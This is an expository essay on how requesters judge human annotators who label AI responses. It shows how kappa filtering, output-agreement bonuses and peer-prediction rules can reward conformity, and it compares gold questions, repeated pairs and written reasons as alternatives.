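Filtering might still be worth the loss if it reliably removed spammers, people who answer without doing the work. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether it does on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers through a combination of checks. In one, 123 people judged the safety of 350 conversations with AI systems, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their working lives, and 40 were spammers.

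The researchers ranked annotators by their average kappa with one another, and by two more elaborate measures, then removed people from the bottom up. On the conversations, removing the 2–4% with the lowest kappa helped, but that is at most about five people. Beyond that, the filter increasingly removed people who were not spammers, while most spammers remained. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. As the researchers removed more people, the average ratings eventually drifted away from those of the real annotators.

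One reason is that real spammers don't behave in the way the filters are designed to detect. Most were indistinguishable from other annotators, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. In a simulation, kappa was good at finding spammers who clicked at random but poor at finding those who always gave the most common answer. The second result is odd because someone who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary. But the simulated spammers all gave the same answer as each other, so they may have raised each other's scores.

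The results come from only two datasets, because few of the 22 that Fleisig and colleagues considered had kept their spammers' answers. The earlier checks may also have mislabelled some people. Even so, the results suggest that a requester who assumes about 15% of annotators are spammers, and so removes the 15% with the lowest agreement, will mostly remove people who aren't spammers.

### What disagreement reveals under a written standard

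The case for treating agreement as evidence of quality is strongest when a task has a written standard, such as Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines. Disagreement then points to a mistake or a gap in the rules.

In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements on AI responses, the researchers and their 70 crowdworkers disagreed about what counts as a harmless response to a harmful prompt. The researchers traced the disagreement to their own criteria, which were too simple, and after they changed their approach, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. If they had assumed that the crowdworkers were careless, they could have replaced many of them and kept the faulty criteria.

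*Cheems* (2025), a project to build and test reward models for Chinese, made it routine to investigate disagreements between annotators. Two annotators judge each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. Where they differ, they discuss the case and settle it by the written guidelines, not by personal judgement. Cases they can't settle go to managers and finally to the developers, who can fill gaps in the guidelines. The more confident annotator may win the discussion without being right, so a requester who wants to report agreement should calculate it from the answers given before discussion.

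This defence supports investigating disagreement more than it supports removing annotators. It is reasonable to drop an annotator who keeps misapplying a clear rule after it has been explained. But someone who has noticed a case the rule doesn't cover could have the same low agreement score, and the requester can only tell the two apart by reading the disputed items.

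## Why paying for agreement favours the obvious answer

An annotator who knows she could lose her job for low agreement has a reason to change her answers. In the last example, one annotator recognised a coded insult against migrants and matched the majority on only 70 of 100 comments. With a cut-off of 75%, she could stay on by labelling five of the 30 hostile comments as harmless. The requester would then have no record of her real judgement of those five comments, whereas if she had answered truthfully and been removed, her labels would still be available.

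Output agreement is a payment rule that gives an annotator a bonus for giving the same answer as another annotator who judged the same item. It appeals to requesters because they don't need to know the right answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) mentions human preferences for training language models as one kind of data that such rules could help collect, but it doesn't report that any AI company pays this way.

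### The case for the bonus

The main argument for output agreement is that it rewards effort. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) models workers who answer two-option questions and can work carefully or skim. Suppose careful work gives the right answer 90% of the time and skimming 60%. By the agreement formula given earlier, an annotator paired with a careful colleague will match on 82% of items if she is careful too, and on 58% if she skims. With a bonus of 25 cents per match, careful work earns her an extra 6 cents per item on average, so it is worth doing if she values the extra time at less than that. With a flat fee, she would earn the same either way.

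More generally, if her colleague is right with probability p, working carefully changes her chance of a match by:

(accuracy when careful − accuracy when skimming) × (2p − 1)

This is positive only when p is above one half. Liu and Chen assume that even people who skim are right at least half the time, which is reasonable for many simple tasks. That assumption fails on pairs like the 30 in the earlier example where a confident tone misled nearly everyone. On those pairs, the bonus pays annotators not to check the facts, because an annotator who goes along with the confident response matches a colleague 82% of the time, while one who checks matches only 14%.

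### When honesty pays

Even an annotator who has already done the work may earn more by hiding what she found. Under output agreement, honesty pays best only if whatever she saw is also the likeliest thing for her peer to have seen. If x is what she saw and y is any other possibility, the condition is:

P(peer saw x, given that I saw x) > P(peer saw y, given that I saw x)

With two options, this means her peer must be more likely than not to share her view. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) call such beliefs "self-dominating" in *Peer Truth Serum*. The condition is easy to meet when two people count the customers in the same restaurant at the same time, because each can expect the other to get the same number. But someone who buys a highly rated product and dislikes it may conclude that they got a bad one and that most other buyers are satisfied. If the site paid reviewers for matching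 each other, this customer could expect to earn more by leaving a good review.

An annotator who finds a mistake in a polished AI response is in much the same position.

### An error that few annotators notice

In the invented table of 100 comparisons used earlier to explain kappa, two annotators each chose response A 70 times and agreed on 64 pairs. Suppose A is always the more polished response, and annotators choose B only when they spot an error in A. Each annotator spots an error in 30 pairs, but the other annotator also spots it in only 12 of those.

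An annotator who has found an error can therefore put the chance that her peer will report B at 12/30, or 0.4, and the chance that he will report A at 0.6. If a match pays 10 cents, reporting B earns her 4 cents on average and reporting A earns her 6. This is true even if she is certain about the error, because the bonus depends only on whether her report matches her peer's. When she has found no error, the chance that her peer will also report A is 52/70, or about 0.74, so she earns more by reporting honestly. The condition therefore holds only for the obvious answer.

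This is what happens to the data if one or both annotators follow the money:

| What the annotators do | Agreement | Pairs where at least one reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 64% | 48 |
| One always reports A, the other is honest | 70% | 30 |
| Both always report A | 100% | 0 |

Once both annotators always report A, neither gains by reporting honestly again, because a report of B will never match. The requester pays the maximum in bonuses and learns nothing about the errors. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to reward polish, even in the 12 pairs where both annotators had seen what was wrong.

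Agreement statistics don't reliably reveal the problem. If both annotators always report A, the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). If each annotator still reports B twice, on different pairs, kappa is about −0.02, but raw agreement is 96%, so a requester who looks only at the percentage would miss the problem. Kappa would miss it too if the requester shuffled the two responses so that the polished one appeared first half the time. It would then be 1, as it was for the annotators who always picked the longer response.

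Comparing each answer with the majority's, rather than with one peer's, puts more pressure on an annotator who disagrees. Liu and Chen find that with enough workers, majority comparison needs a smaller bonus to produce the same effort. But suppose the annotator who found the error has five peers, each with an independent 0.4 chance of reporting B. The chance that most of them report B is only about 0.32, so an honest answer is even less likely to earn the bonus than it was with one peer.

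A payment rule could still use her discovery. Before she read the pair, she would have put the chance of her peer reporting B at 0.3, and seeing the error raised her estimate to 0.4. Output agreement still gives her no reason to report B, because 0.4 is below one half, but some other payment rules reward the increase.

### What annotators know that others know

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, conclude that output agreement can collect only common knowledge, meaning facts that everybody knows, that everybody knows everybody knows, and so on. Suppose two people are labelling photos and both can recognise a dog, but only one can recognise a dachshund. "Dog" is then common knowledge between them, but "dachshund" isn't, however sure that one person is. For the same reason, someone who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" in case their partner doesn't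 recognise it.

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both people give the best answer that their common knowledge supports. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and in this one, anybody who did so would lose money. They also prove that no payment rule can guarantee anything more specific without an assumption about how people's knowledge is related. This is a partial defence of output agreement, since any rival rule designed to collect private knowledge must rely on an assumption that might be false. Any such rule can also have equilibria in which people ignore what they saw.

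Annotators can also end up with an answer worse than their common knowledge would support. Waggoner and Chen show this with an abstract example, which translates easily into 100 pairs of AI responses:

| Number of pairs | Better response | First annotator notices | Second annotator notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | No error | No error |
| 35 | B, because A has a subtle error | An error | No error |
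| 25 | B, because A has an obvious error | An error | An error |

The first annotator notices every error but can't tell which ones others would notice. The second notices only the obvious ones. Both know these numbers, and each earns a bonus when their answers match.

When the second annotator sees no error, A is the better response in 40 cases out of 75, so his honest answer is A. The first annotator works this out. When she sees an error, there is a 35/60 chance (about 58%) that it is subtle and he will report A, so she reports A too. She already reports A when there is no error, so she now reports it every time. The second annotator works that out and reports A even for obvious errors. Both therefore choose A in all 100 pairs, although B is better in 60 of them and they both saw the error in 25.

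Someone who knew only the overall numbers would have done better by always choosing B. Waggoner and Chen show that both people can even end up giving an answer that is almost always wrong. Few annotators will know the numbers needed or reason through all these steps, but the first step alone is enough to remove every subtle error from the data.

The same chain of reasoning does less damage to numerical ratings if the payment depends on how close two ratings are. Waggoner and Chen prove that when the penalty is the square of the distance between the ratings, this reasoning leads people to the average that common knowledge supports. An annotator with unusual knowledge would still have a reason to move her rating towards other people's.

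### Matching a partner in the ESP game

The best-known use of output agreement is the ESP game, in which members of the public labelled images for fun. The game paired players at random and showed both the same image. Each player typed words without seeing the other's, and the first word both had typed became the image's label. The pair then scored points and moved on to the next image. Each pair had two and a half minutes to label up to 15 images. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played, producing more than 50 million labels.

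Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, modelled a round in two stages. Each player first decides how hard to think, then chooses the order in which to type the words that come to mind. With low effort, players think only of the most common words that fit the image, while high effort can produce any suitable word. When every match scores the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type the most common words first, unless all words are equally common. Low effort is the best choice even against a partner who is making a high effort, so one player's effort gives the other no reason to try harder.

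Data from Google's version of the game fits this prediction. Google gave more points for more descriptive labels, but Jain and Parkes report that Weber and colleagues still found many colours, synonyms and generic words. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man". Weber and colleagues also built a program that predicted the next label from an image's "taboo words", which players could no longer use, often because earlier players had already agreed on them. The program did not use the image itself, but it matched human players 81% of the time on images with at least one taboo word, so high agreement was possible without any new information about the picture.

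Jain and Parkes also analysed a version of the game in which players prefer to match on rare words, a preference that a different scoring system might create. In that version, typing the most common words first is a losing strategy, and typing the rarest first is an equilibrium. This result is theoretical, and the weak effect of Google's extra points suggests that a small reward for detail may not be enough.

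In the ESP game, a player who has typed "bird" can add "woodcock" if the partner hasn't matched the first word yet. An annotator doing a pairwise comparison can choose only A or B, so choosing the obvious answer rules out reporting the less obvious one.

### A slight preference forced into two options

Both models treat what a person knows as one of a few distinct possibilities, such as seeing an error or not. Annotators usually have a more graded impression, such as that B is slightly better or that A is much better, and must turn it into a single choice. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies output agreement in that case.

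In the main example, people grade an essay "high" or "low". Each grader's impression is the sum of two numbers, one shared by everybody and one personal, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the teacher asks for "high" whenever the impression is above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should report "high". But about half of that impression probably comes from the grader's personal reaction, so the best guess for a peer's impression is only about 0.055. The peer's impression has about a 48% chance of being above 0.1, so a grader paid for agreement earns more by reporting "low".

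If graders just above the line switch to "low", the line effectively moves up, perhaps to 0.13. Graders just above the new line then have the same reason to switch, so the line keeps moving until everybody reports "low" for every essay. A line below 0 moves the other way until everybody reports "high". A line at exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small error in setting it starts the same drift. For this example, Frongillo and colleagues conclude that a rule that looked useful under the older theory becomes "entirely useless".

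The same arithmetic applies to annotators who slightly favour longer responses. Suppose a positive impression means that the annotator prefers the longer of two responses, a negative one means that she prefers the shorter, and the average impression is 0.5 instead of 0. If everybody answers honestly, they choose the shorter response about 36% of the time. An annotator whose impression is −0.2 prefers the shorter response, but there is a 55% chance that her peer prefers the longer one. If everybody who would gain by switching did so, the shorter response's share would fall from 36% to 24%. Two more rounds of the same reasoning would reduce it to 8% and then to less than 1%. The reward model would learn that people almost always prefer the longer response, even though more than a third of honest judgements favoured the shorter one.

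Real annotators rarely see each other's answers, so they would have to work out in advance that the obvious answer pays more, or learn it gradually from their bonuses. The drift toward that answer may therefore be slow or never start. If it does start, it begins with close pairs, where an annotator gives up least by switching, and those are also the pairs where accurate labels matter most for training a reward model.

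### What people did when researchers paid them to match

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested payment rules of this kind on Mechanical Turk with a story about Halloween. Each player secretly received a sweet from a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, while the other gave out M&M's 70% of the time. Players then told a clown which sweet they had received, and the clown paid them based on their own claim and those of other players.

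One version of the experiment used plain output agreement. Players in groups of three earned $1.50 in a round if their claim matched that of a randomly chosen partner and $0.10 if it didn't, and received their average over 20 rounds as a bonus. The honesty condition held in this game. From the odds they had read, players with a gummy bear could work out that a partner had a 66% chance of having one too, and players with an M&M could work out that the chance of a partner also having an M&M was 59%. Players could therefore expect to earn the most by being honest, provided everyone else was honest.

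Everybody could earn even more by always making the same claim, whatever sweet they got, since this paid $1.50 every round instead of an average of $0.98. In 36% of the 104 games, all three players ended up always claiming gummy bears. Fewer than 4% of games ended with all three being honest, although about a third of players had started out honest. Always claiming M&M's would have paid just as well, but players preferred gummy bears, which were slightly more common overall (55%). In an exit survey, some said they settled on gummy bears once they realised that other players were more likely to get them.

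Gao and colleagues also paid some players a flat $0.90 per round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, even though lying would not have reduced their pay. The researchers conclude that paying people by comparing their reports can do harm when reporting honestly takes no more effort than reporting strategically.

This is good evidence that people can find a profitable shared answer without talking to each other, but the game made it easy. Players stayed in the same group for 20 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each one. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, which annotators aren't normally told. The players on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so pay may not be the only reason for the difference in honesty. And every player already knew which sweet they had, whereas an annotator has to read and think to form an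 opinion, so Liu and Chen's argument that the bonus rewards effort didn't apply to the game.

Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2011) that involved real work. Online workers analysed written material under a range of social and financial incentives. Their answers were more accurate when they had money at stake and were asked to think about how their peers would respond. Under one of the incentives, workers were told of a more elaborate rule than output agreement, so the result doesn't show that a simple bonus for matching would have done as well. But it is evidence against the idea that tying pay to other people's answers always makes work worse. When most people can find the right answer with some effort, thinking about careful colleagues may encourage them to make it.

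Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 rules for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and found only limited and generally weak evidence that the rules affect people's honesty. None of the experiments in the review paid people to agree about which of two AI responses was better.

### What annotators would have to know

The bonus can distort answers in the way the theory predicts only if annotators know they are scored by agreement. Lehmann points out that incentives don't work if people don't understand them, and that most of the rules in the review are too complicated to explain. Output agreement is an exception because a requester can describe it in a sentence, which makes it practical but also makes the profitable strategy easy to see. A requester who measures agreement without telling annotators should have less effect on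 their answers, at least until they guess why they missed a bonus or had a batch rejected.

Annotators must also be able to guess what the majority will say. An annotator who has no idea what others think can rely only on her own reaction, so her honest answer is also her best guess. People can guess badly, as the Democrats and Independents did when they predicted what would offend Republicans. Guessing is probably easier when one response is visibly longer, tidier or more confident. If so, the bonus would add to biases that annotators already have.

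Lehmann notes that the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view, would lead people to report their own opinion under output agreement. An annotator who finds an error and assumes that everybody else saw it too will report B. An annotator who realises that few others will have seen it has a stronger reason to hide it, so the rule may discourage honest answers from people with specialist knowledge more than from people who merely think they have it.

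Finally, the money has to matter more to annotators than giving an honest answer. Some people will report what they saw even if they earn less for it, but annotators can lose other things besides a bonus.

### Rejected work and consensus meetings

On Mechanical Turk, a requester could reject finished work, pay nothing for it and still keep it. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 437 comments about rejection from a study of 391 American workers. Many workers accepted that poor work deserved rejection, but they also described losing pay because of broken forms, unclear criteria and decisions that nobody would explain. A rejection also lowers a worker's approval rate, which other requesters use to decide whom to admit. Gao and colleagues, for example, accepted only workers with more than 95% of their past tasks approved. Ten rejections would exclude a worker with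 200 finished tasks.

Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) report that some requesters reject work in bulk when they don't get the results they expected, which lowers the approval scores of good and bad workers alike. They attribute some of these rejections to incomplete instructions or unfair pay.

McInnis and colleagues identify seven sources of risk in their participants' comments, and disagreeing with other workers isn't one of them. Their study is therefore evidence that workers fear rejection, but not that they change their answers to match a majority. It does show how much a worker could lose if a requester rejected unusual answers. Workers tried to protect themselves by choosing tasks with clear, concrete criteria. An annotator who has already accepted a vaguer task, such as choosing the better response, may find it safest to pick the one other people are likely to choose.

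People who rate AI responses for Google give a more direct account. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One said she compared two responses to a prompt and chose the one that better fitted the guidelines. Other raters then judged the same cases, and if their ratings differed, they held a "consensus meeting". In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

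Casilli, a sociologist whom Bansal interviewed, said working together in this way can improve accuracy, but people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the result. The Cheems project had written guidelines meant to settle such disputes. The Google rater said her guidelines often changed too quickly for people to apply them consistently, which would leave people with stronger personalities to decide more of the disputes.

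Time and expertise also affect who wins a disagreement. Another rater told Bansal that her time limit for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, and that she had to read, check and rate about 500 words or more in that time. In December 2024, Google had told contractors to stop skipping prompts on subjects they didn't know, and to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Someone who spots a mistake in an answer about chemotherapy may therefore have to defend that judgement to a colleague who knows nothing about the subject and has no time to look it up.

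This is one worker's description of the meetings, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. The pressure she described came from a colleague after both had given their ratings, and she didn't mention a bonus for matching, so her case isn't output agreement. Google said that such ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if the ratings only measure quality, the system would look better than it is if a rater was talked out of reporting a mistake. Unless somebody keeps the original ratings, the record won't show that the two raters first disagreed.

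## Evaluating annotators without rewarding conformity

Output agreement pays annotators for matching each other's answers, so an annotator who spots an error that most of her colleagues miss earns more by hiding it. It is the simplest form of peer prediction, a family of payment rules that use other annotators' answers to make honest reporting profitable when nobody knows the correct answer. More elaborate peer prediction rules try to pay her for what she found. Requesters can also evaluate her without using her colleagues' answers, by comparing her answers with known ones, with her own earlier answers or with the reasons she gives.

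### Paying more for a match on a rarer answer

The peer truth serum, which Faltings and colleagues proposed, still pays an annotator only when she matches a peer, but it pays more if the answer is rare:

payment for a match on x = 1 / (share of all answers that are x)

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, A was always the more polished response and annotators reported B 30% of the time. A match on B therefore scores 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and a match on A scores 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If an annotator has found an error in A, her peer has a 0.4 chance of reporting B. She averages 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, if she honestly reports B, and 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, if she conforms and reports A. If she has found no error, she averages about 1.06 for reporting A and about 0.86 for reporting B, so honest reporting has the higher average score in both cases.

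The error no longer has to be one her peer probably saw too. Seeing it only has to raise her estimate of B proportionally more than her estimate of any other answer.

The requester needs a good estimate of each answer's overall share, and should keep it up to date. If the shares stay fixed at 70% for A and 30% for B, annotators who all report B for every pair earn 3.33 each time, compared with an average of 1.14 for honest answers. If the requester recalculates the shares from current answers, B's share rises to 100% and a match pays only 1.

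Zhang and colleagues point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that bonus thresholds can also make dishonest reporting attractive. Someone who always reports B has a 30% chance of the top payment on each pair, compared with 12% for an honest annotator. Her average payment is lower, but she may still prefer this strategy if only exceptional scores earn a bonus. For tasks with two options, Zhang and colleagues propose fixing in advance what share of the scored reports each answer makes up. With a 70–30 split, if an annotator reports A for all 100 pairs, the requester switches 30 of them, picked at random, to B before scoring her. She would then match an honest peer on 58% of pairs, compared with 64% if she had been honest.

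Lehmann describes two field trials of the peer truth serum, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers answering questions about themselves. Data quality improved slightly in both, though it isn't clear that participants understood how the rule worked.

### Asking annotators to predict other people's answers

The economist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person two questions: what their own answer is, and what share of people will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

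score for answer x = ln(actual share of x / average predicted share of x)

In the same example, suppose that 60% of annotators notice the error in a quarter of the pairs, and 20% notice one in the rest. B's overall share is still 30%, and an annotator who sees an error still has a 0.4 chance that a peer saw it too. Annotators can't tell which kind of pair they have, so those who see an error predict that 40% will report B, and those who don't predict about 26%. When 60% report B, the average prediction, calculated as a geometric mean, is about 33.5%, so B scores ln(0.60/0.335), or 0.58.

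| | Pair where 60% see the error | Pair where 20% see it | Average for someone who has seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports B | 0.58 | −0.34 | 0.12 |
| Reports A | −0.49 | 0.12 | −0.19 |

Honesty loses on some pairs but wins on average, even though she still expects most people to report A.

The original version needs a large group for every item, so projects that collect one judgement per pair can't use it. Later versions work with two or three people. The theory also assumes that people start from the same beliefs, but Lehmann notes that public datasets often show very different beliefs.

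Because the scoring is hard to explain, Prelec suggested simply telling people that honesty would maximise their reward. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one study, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77% on average. Those who received the assurance said 47%, close to the 44% that people donated when the money was real. This is evidence that the assurance works, not that the scoring does. The assurance may also be false, because honesty maximises the reward only if other people are honest too.

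### Subtracting agreement across different items

Other scoring rules compare how often two annotators agree on the same item with how often their answers match across different items. In one version, which Zhang and colleagues call correlated agreement, an annotator choosing between two options gains a point if her answer matches her peer's on the same pair and loses a point if it matches her peer's answer on a different pair. The annotator who has found an error expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points for reporting B and 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for reporting A. Two annotators who always report A score zero because their answers match on every pair and across pairs. Two honest annotators score 0.64 − 0.58 = 0.06 on average, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa.

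The multi-item rule requires each annotator to judge several items, and answers must mean the same thing from one item to the next. The second requirement is a serious problem for comparisons of AI responses. So far, A has always been the polished response, but a careful requester would shuffle the two, so "first" and "second" would each make up half of all answers. The peer truth serum would then pay 2 for any match, so reporting the error would earn 0.8 and hiding it 1.2. Under the multi-item rule, reporting it would earn −0.1 and hiding it 0.1, so both rules would again reward conformity. The requester could fix this by recording answers as "polished" and "less polished", but would have to know in advance which feature misleads people. The Bayesian truth serum avoids the problem because annotators make predictions about each pair.

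*Carrot and Stick* (2024) starts from the fact that comparisons aren't interchangeable. Its rule combines a bonus and a penalty based on three annotators' reports. It assumes that preferences are roughly transitive, meaning that people who prefer X to Y and Y to Z tend to prefer X to Z. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) extends the approach to whole rankings and tests it on simulated data and a dataset of sushi preferences. Both methods would suit projects that rank several responses to one prompt better than projects that compare only two.

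Annotators who share a shortcut can also outscore honest annotators under the multi-item rule. If they all pick the longer response and the response order is shuffled, they agree every time on the same pair but only half the time across different pairs, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest annotators score 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14.

### Whether peer prediction makes things worse

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) based a general objection on this weakness in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*. Gao had also worked on the Halloween experiment. The paper's main example is students grading one another's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but anybody can see its length and formatting at a glance. Gao and colleagues assume that the glance takes no effort, gives every student the same impression and reveals nothing about quality.

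They prove that, under these conditions, no rule based only on students' reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading is the best outcome for everybody, unless the teacher knows beforehand how students' impressions are distributed. Otherwise, the teacher can't tell agreement about quality from agreement about length.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown then suppose that teaching assistants can grade some of the essays. The teacher rewards students for matching the assistant's grade on those essays, and either gives them a fixed reward for the rest or uses peer prediction. They prove that, for every peer-prediction rule they knew of, using it instead of the fixed reward doesn't reduce the number of essays the assistants need to check, and can increase it.

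Paying annotators to agree can force a requester to check more of their work. Suppose careful work takes an annotator effort she values at 10 cents per item, and earns her 50 cents more than a glance would when the requester checks the item. If pay for unchecked items is fixed, the requester has to check 10/50, or 20%, to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose the requester then adds a 10-cent bonus for matching a peer on unchecked items, and all her colleagues judge items by length. She matches them every time if she does the same, but only half the time if she works carefully, so careful work loses her an average of 5 cents in bonuses per unchecked item. The requester must now check about 27%. Even if all the annotators could switch to careful work together and then agreed on 82% of items, they would be better off only if the requester checked more than about 23%.

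Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that the objection depends on three assumptions. First, it assumes that rewards are fixed, but a requester who can double the reward for checked answers needs only half as many checks. Second, it assumes that pay is added up item by item, but a tournament that pays people by rank can motivate effort more cheaply. Third, it assumes that everyone forms the same impression of an item without effort, which lets people who make no effort agree perfectly.

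Xu and colleagues also simulated 50 workers and measured what share of answers a requester would have to check to motivate as much effort as peer prediction does at the same cost. At a moderately high level of effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum each did better than checking 60% of answers. But the simulated workers always reported what they saw, even if it was unpopular, and those who made no effort answered at random instead of using a shared shortcut. The simulation therefore shows that peer prediction can reward effort where conformity isn't a danger.

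For comparisons of AI responses, the objection seems closer to the truth than the simulation. Xu and colleagues accept that it may be "a very strong critique" where annotators can rely on impressions that take little effort to form, such as how authoritative a response sounds. The same kind of impression misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. A requester who can afford to check some answers should therefore probably base bonuses on those answers rather than on agreement with peers.

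### Gold questions and whose answer they contain

Requesters usually check annotators' work with gold questions, which have known answers. These work best when the answer is certain and annotators can't tell them apart from ordinary items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) therefore proposes choosing preference questions with highly certain answers, and warns that annotators can defeat gold questions by colluding. Questions with certain answers also tend to be easy. If the worse response is always gibberish, an annotator who never checks facts such as dates can still pass. To catch such annotators, the requester needs pairs in which the more polished response contains a known mistake.

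Gold texts can also be a weak check if they all have the same expected answer. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), native speakers judged whether texts conflicted with values in their culture. Each set of 50 texts included ten that the researchers already considered very likely to be inappropriate, and annotators in each language had to mark more than 95% of those ten as inappropriate. An annotator who marked every text inappropriate would have passed. Adding a few gold texts with the opposite answer would have caught this.

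On subjective questions, gold answers reflect the requester's own view. *MultiProSE* (2025) labels Arabic texts for sentiment and emotion, among other things. One of its authors wrote the gold answers, and annotators had to match more than 70% of them to qualify. The project told annotators when they answered a gold question wrong, and discarded work that later fell below the threshold. Someone who found a text sad when the author found it angry would lose marks and learn which answer the author expected. This is reasonable training if the goal is for everyone to apply the author's definitions, but if the goal is to learn how readers feel, it replaces their reactions with one person's.

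### Checking preference annotators against experts or themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, examined how many items a company would have to check to evaluate an annotator who compares AI responses. They assume that she judges some share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If an expert labels the same pairs, the chance that the two agree on a pair is:

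agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c is the average over all pairs of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first response and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 95%, c is 0.81 and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90% of the time. If both are 60%, c is 0.04 and she agrees 52% of the time. Someone who flips a coin for every pair agrees 50% of the time, so agreement with the expert on close pairs is almost no evidence that an annotator is careful.

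Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve on four public datasets. On three of them, telling a fully careful annotator from a less careful one required checking about 100 to 500 items. The fourth consisted mostly of clear-cut pairs and needed far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company would have to recheck a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that it might as well hire experts to do the annotation.

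They propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead. This needs no expert, and an unusual taste doesn't count against anyone. If a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2, her agreement with herself is:

self-agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their experiments on pay. At that value, a fully careful annotator repeats her answer 99% of the time, and one who is careful with 80% of pairs does so 89% of the time. By a standard calculation, about 40 repeated pairs would be enough to tell the two annotators apart fairly reliably.

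That value of δ looks optimistic. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported 68% consistency after three days. Its participants had more than two options, so the formula doesn't fit exactly, but if they were all careful, δ would be near 0.64. The two annotators would then score 68% and 64%, and the requester would need about 1,000 repeated pairs. Asking again sooner would raise consistency, but partly because people would remember their answers.

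In Liu and colleagues' model, paying annotators in proportion to their share of consistent answers also works better than paying a single bonus for passing a threshold. Quadrupling the number of repeated pairs cuts the company's loss from not observing effort directly to about a quarter of its original size under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a threshold.

#### Consistent for the wrong reason

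Abercrombie and colleagues' *Consistency is Key* (2025) uses annotators' consistency over time to separate different reasons for variation in labels. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators re-rated a sample of images after five months. Their new ratings correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ones, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. Some of the disagreement between annotators was therefore stable, but a stable difference may come from taste or from a misunderstanding.

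An annotator who thinks "helpful" means "detailed" will pick the longer response both times and pass the consistency check. Liu and colleagues' model leaves out such annotators because it assumes that everyone either judges carefully or chooses at random. Paying annotators for consistency gives them all a reason to adopt a simple rule like this, since choosing by length is easier to repeat than a careful judgement of two close responses. Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also change majority labels, as it did in Ghafouri and colleagues' data, without improving them.

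Showing annotators the same pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time, would catch people who always click on the left. Repeating a pair with padding added to the shorter response might reveal that an annotator is choosing by length, though the requester would have to suspect this first.

### Asking for reasons

A written reason can help an annotator who caught an error that her colleagues missed. If she writes that a response gives the wrong year for a treaty, the requester can look up the year instead of judging her answer by how many people agreed with her. A reason can also expose a consistent misreading of the task, such as "B is better because it is longer".

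Typing a 30-word reason at 40 words a minute takes 45 seconds, which would add at least half to the time that Hosking and colleagues' annotators typically spent scoring a pair. A requester who doesn't pay for that time can expect vague answers. Annotators can also fake their reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large dataset of preferences from several countries, used both attention tests and written justifications. The researchers removed more than 350 annotators who failed multiple checks, and their audits looked for people who copied and pasted their feedback or seemed to have used AI to write it. A specific claim that turns out to be true is better evidence that an annotator read the responses than good writing, which is now weak evidence.

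To save money, a requester might ask for reasons only when annotators disagree with the majority. That would make disagreeing slower and more tiring, which would bring back the pressure to conform. Asking for reasons on a random sample of items avoids this.

### Keeping every annotator's label

A requester who stores only the majority vote can't revisit any of these decisions. Storing the share of annotators who chose each response keeps more information. If three out of five annotators prefer A, training on the majority label keeps pushing A's score further above B's, as if everyone had agreed. When the model is trained on the 60% share instead, the target is a gap of about 0.41 between the scores. The same kind of model can be used in both cases.

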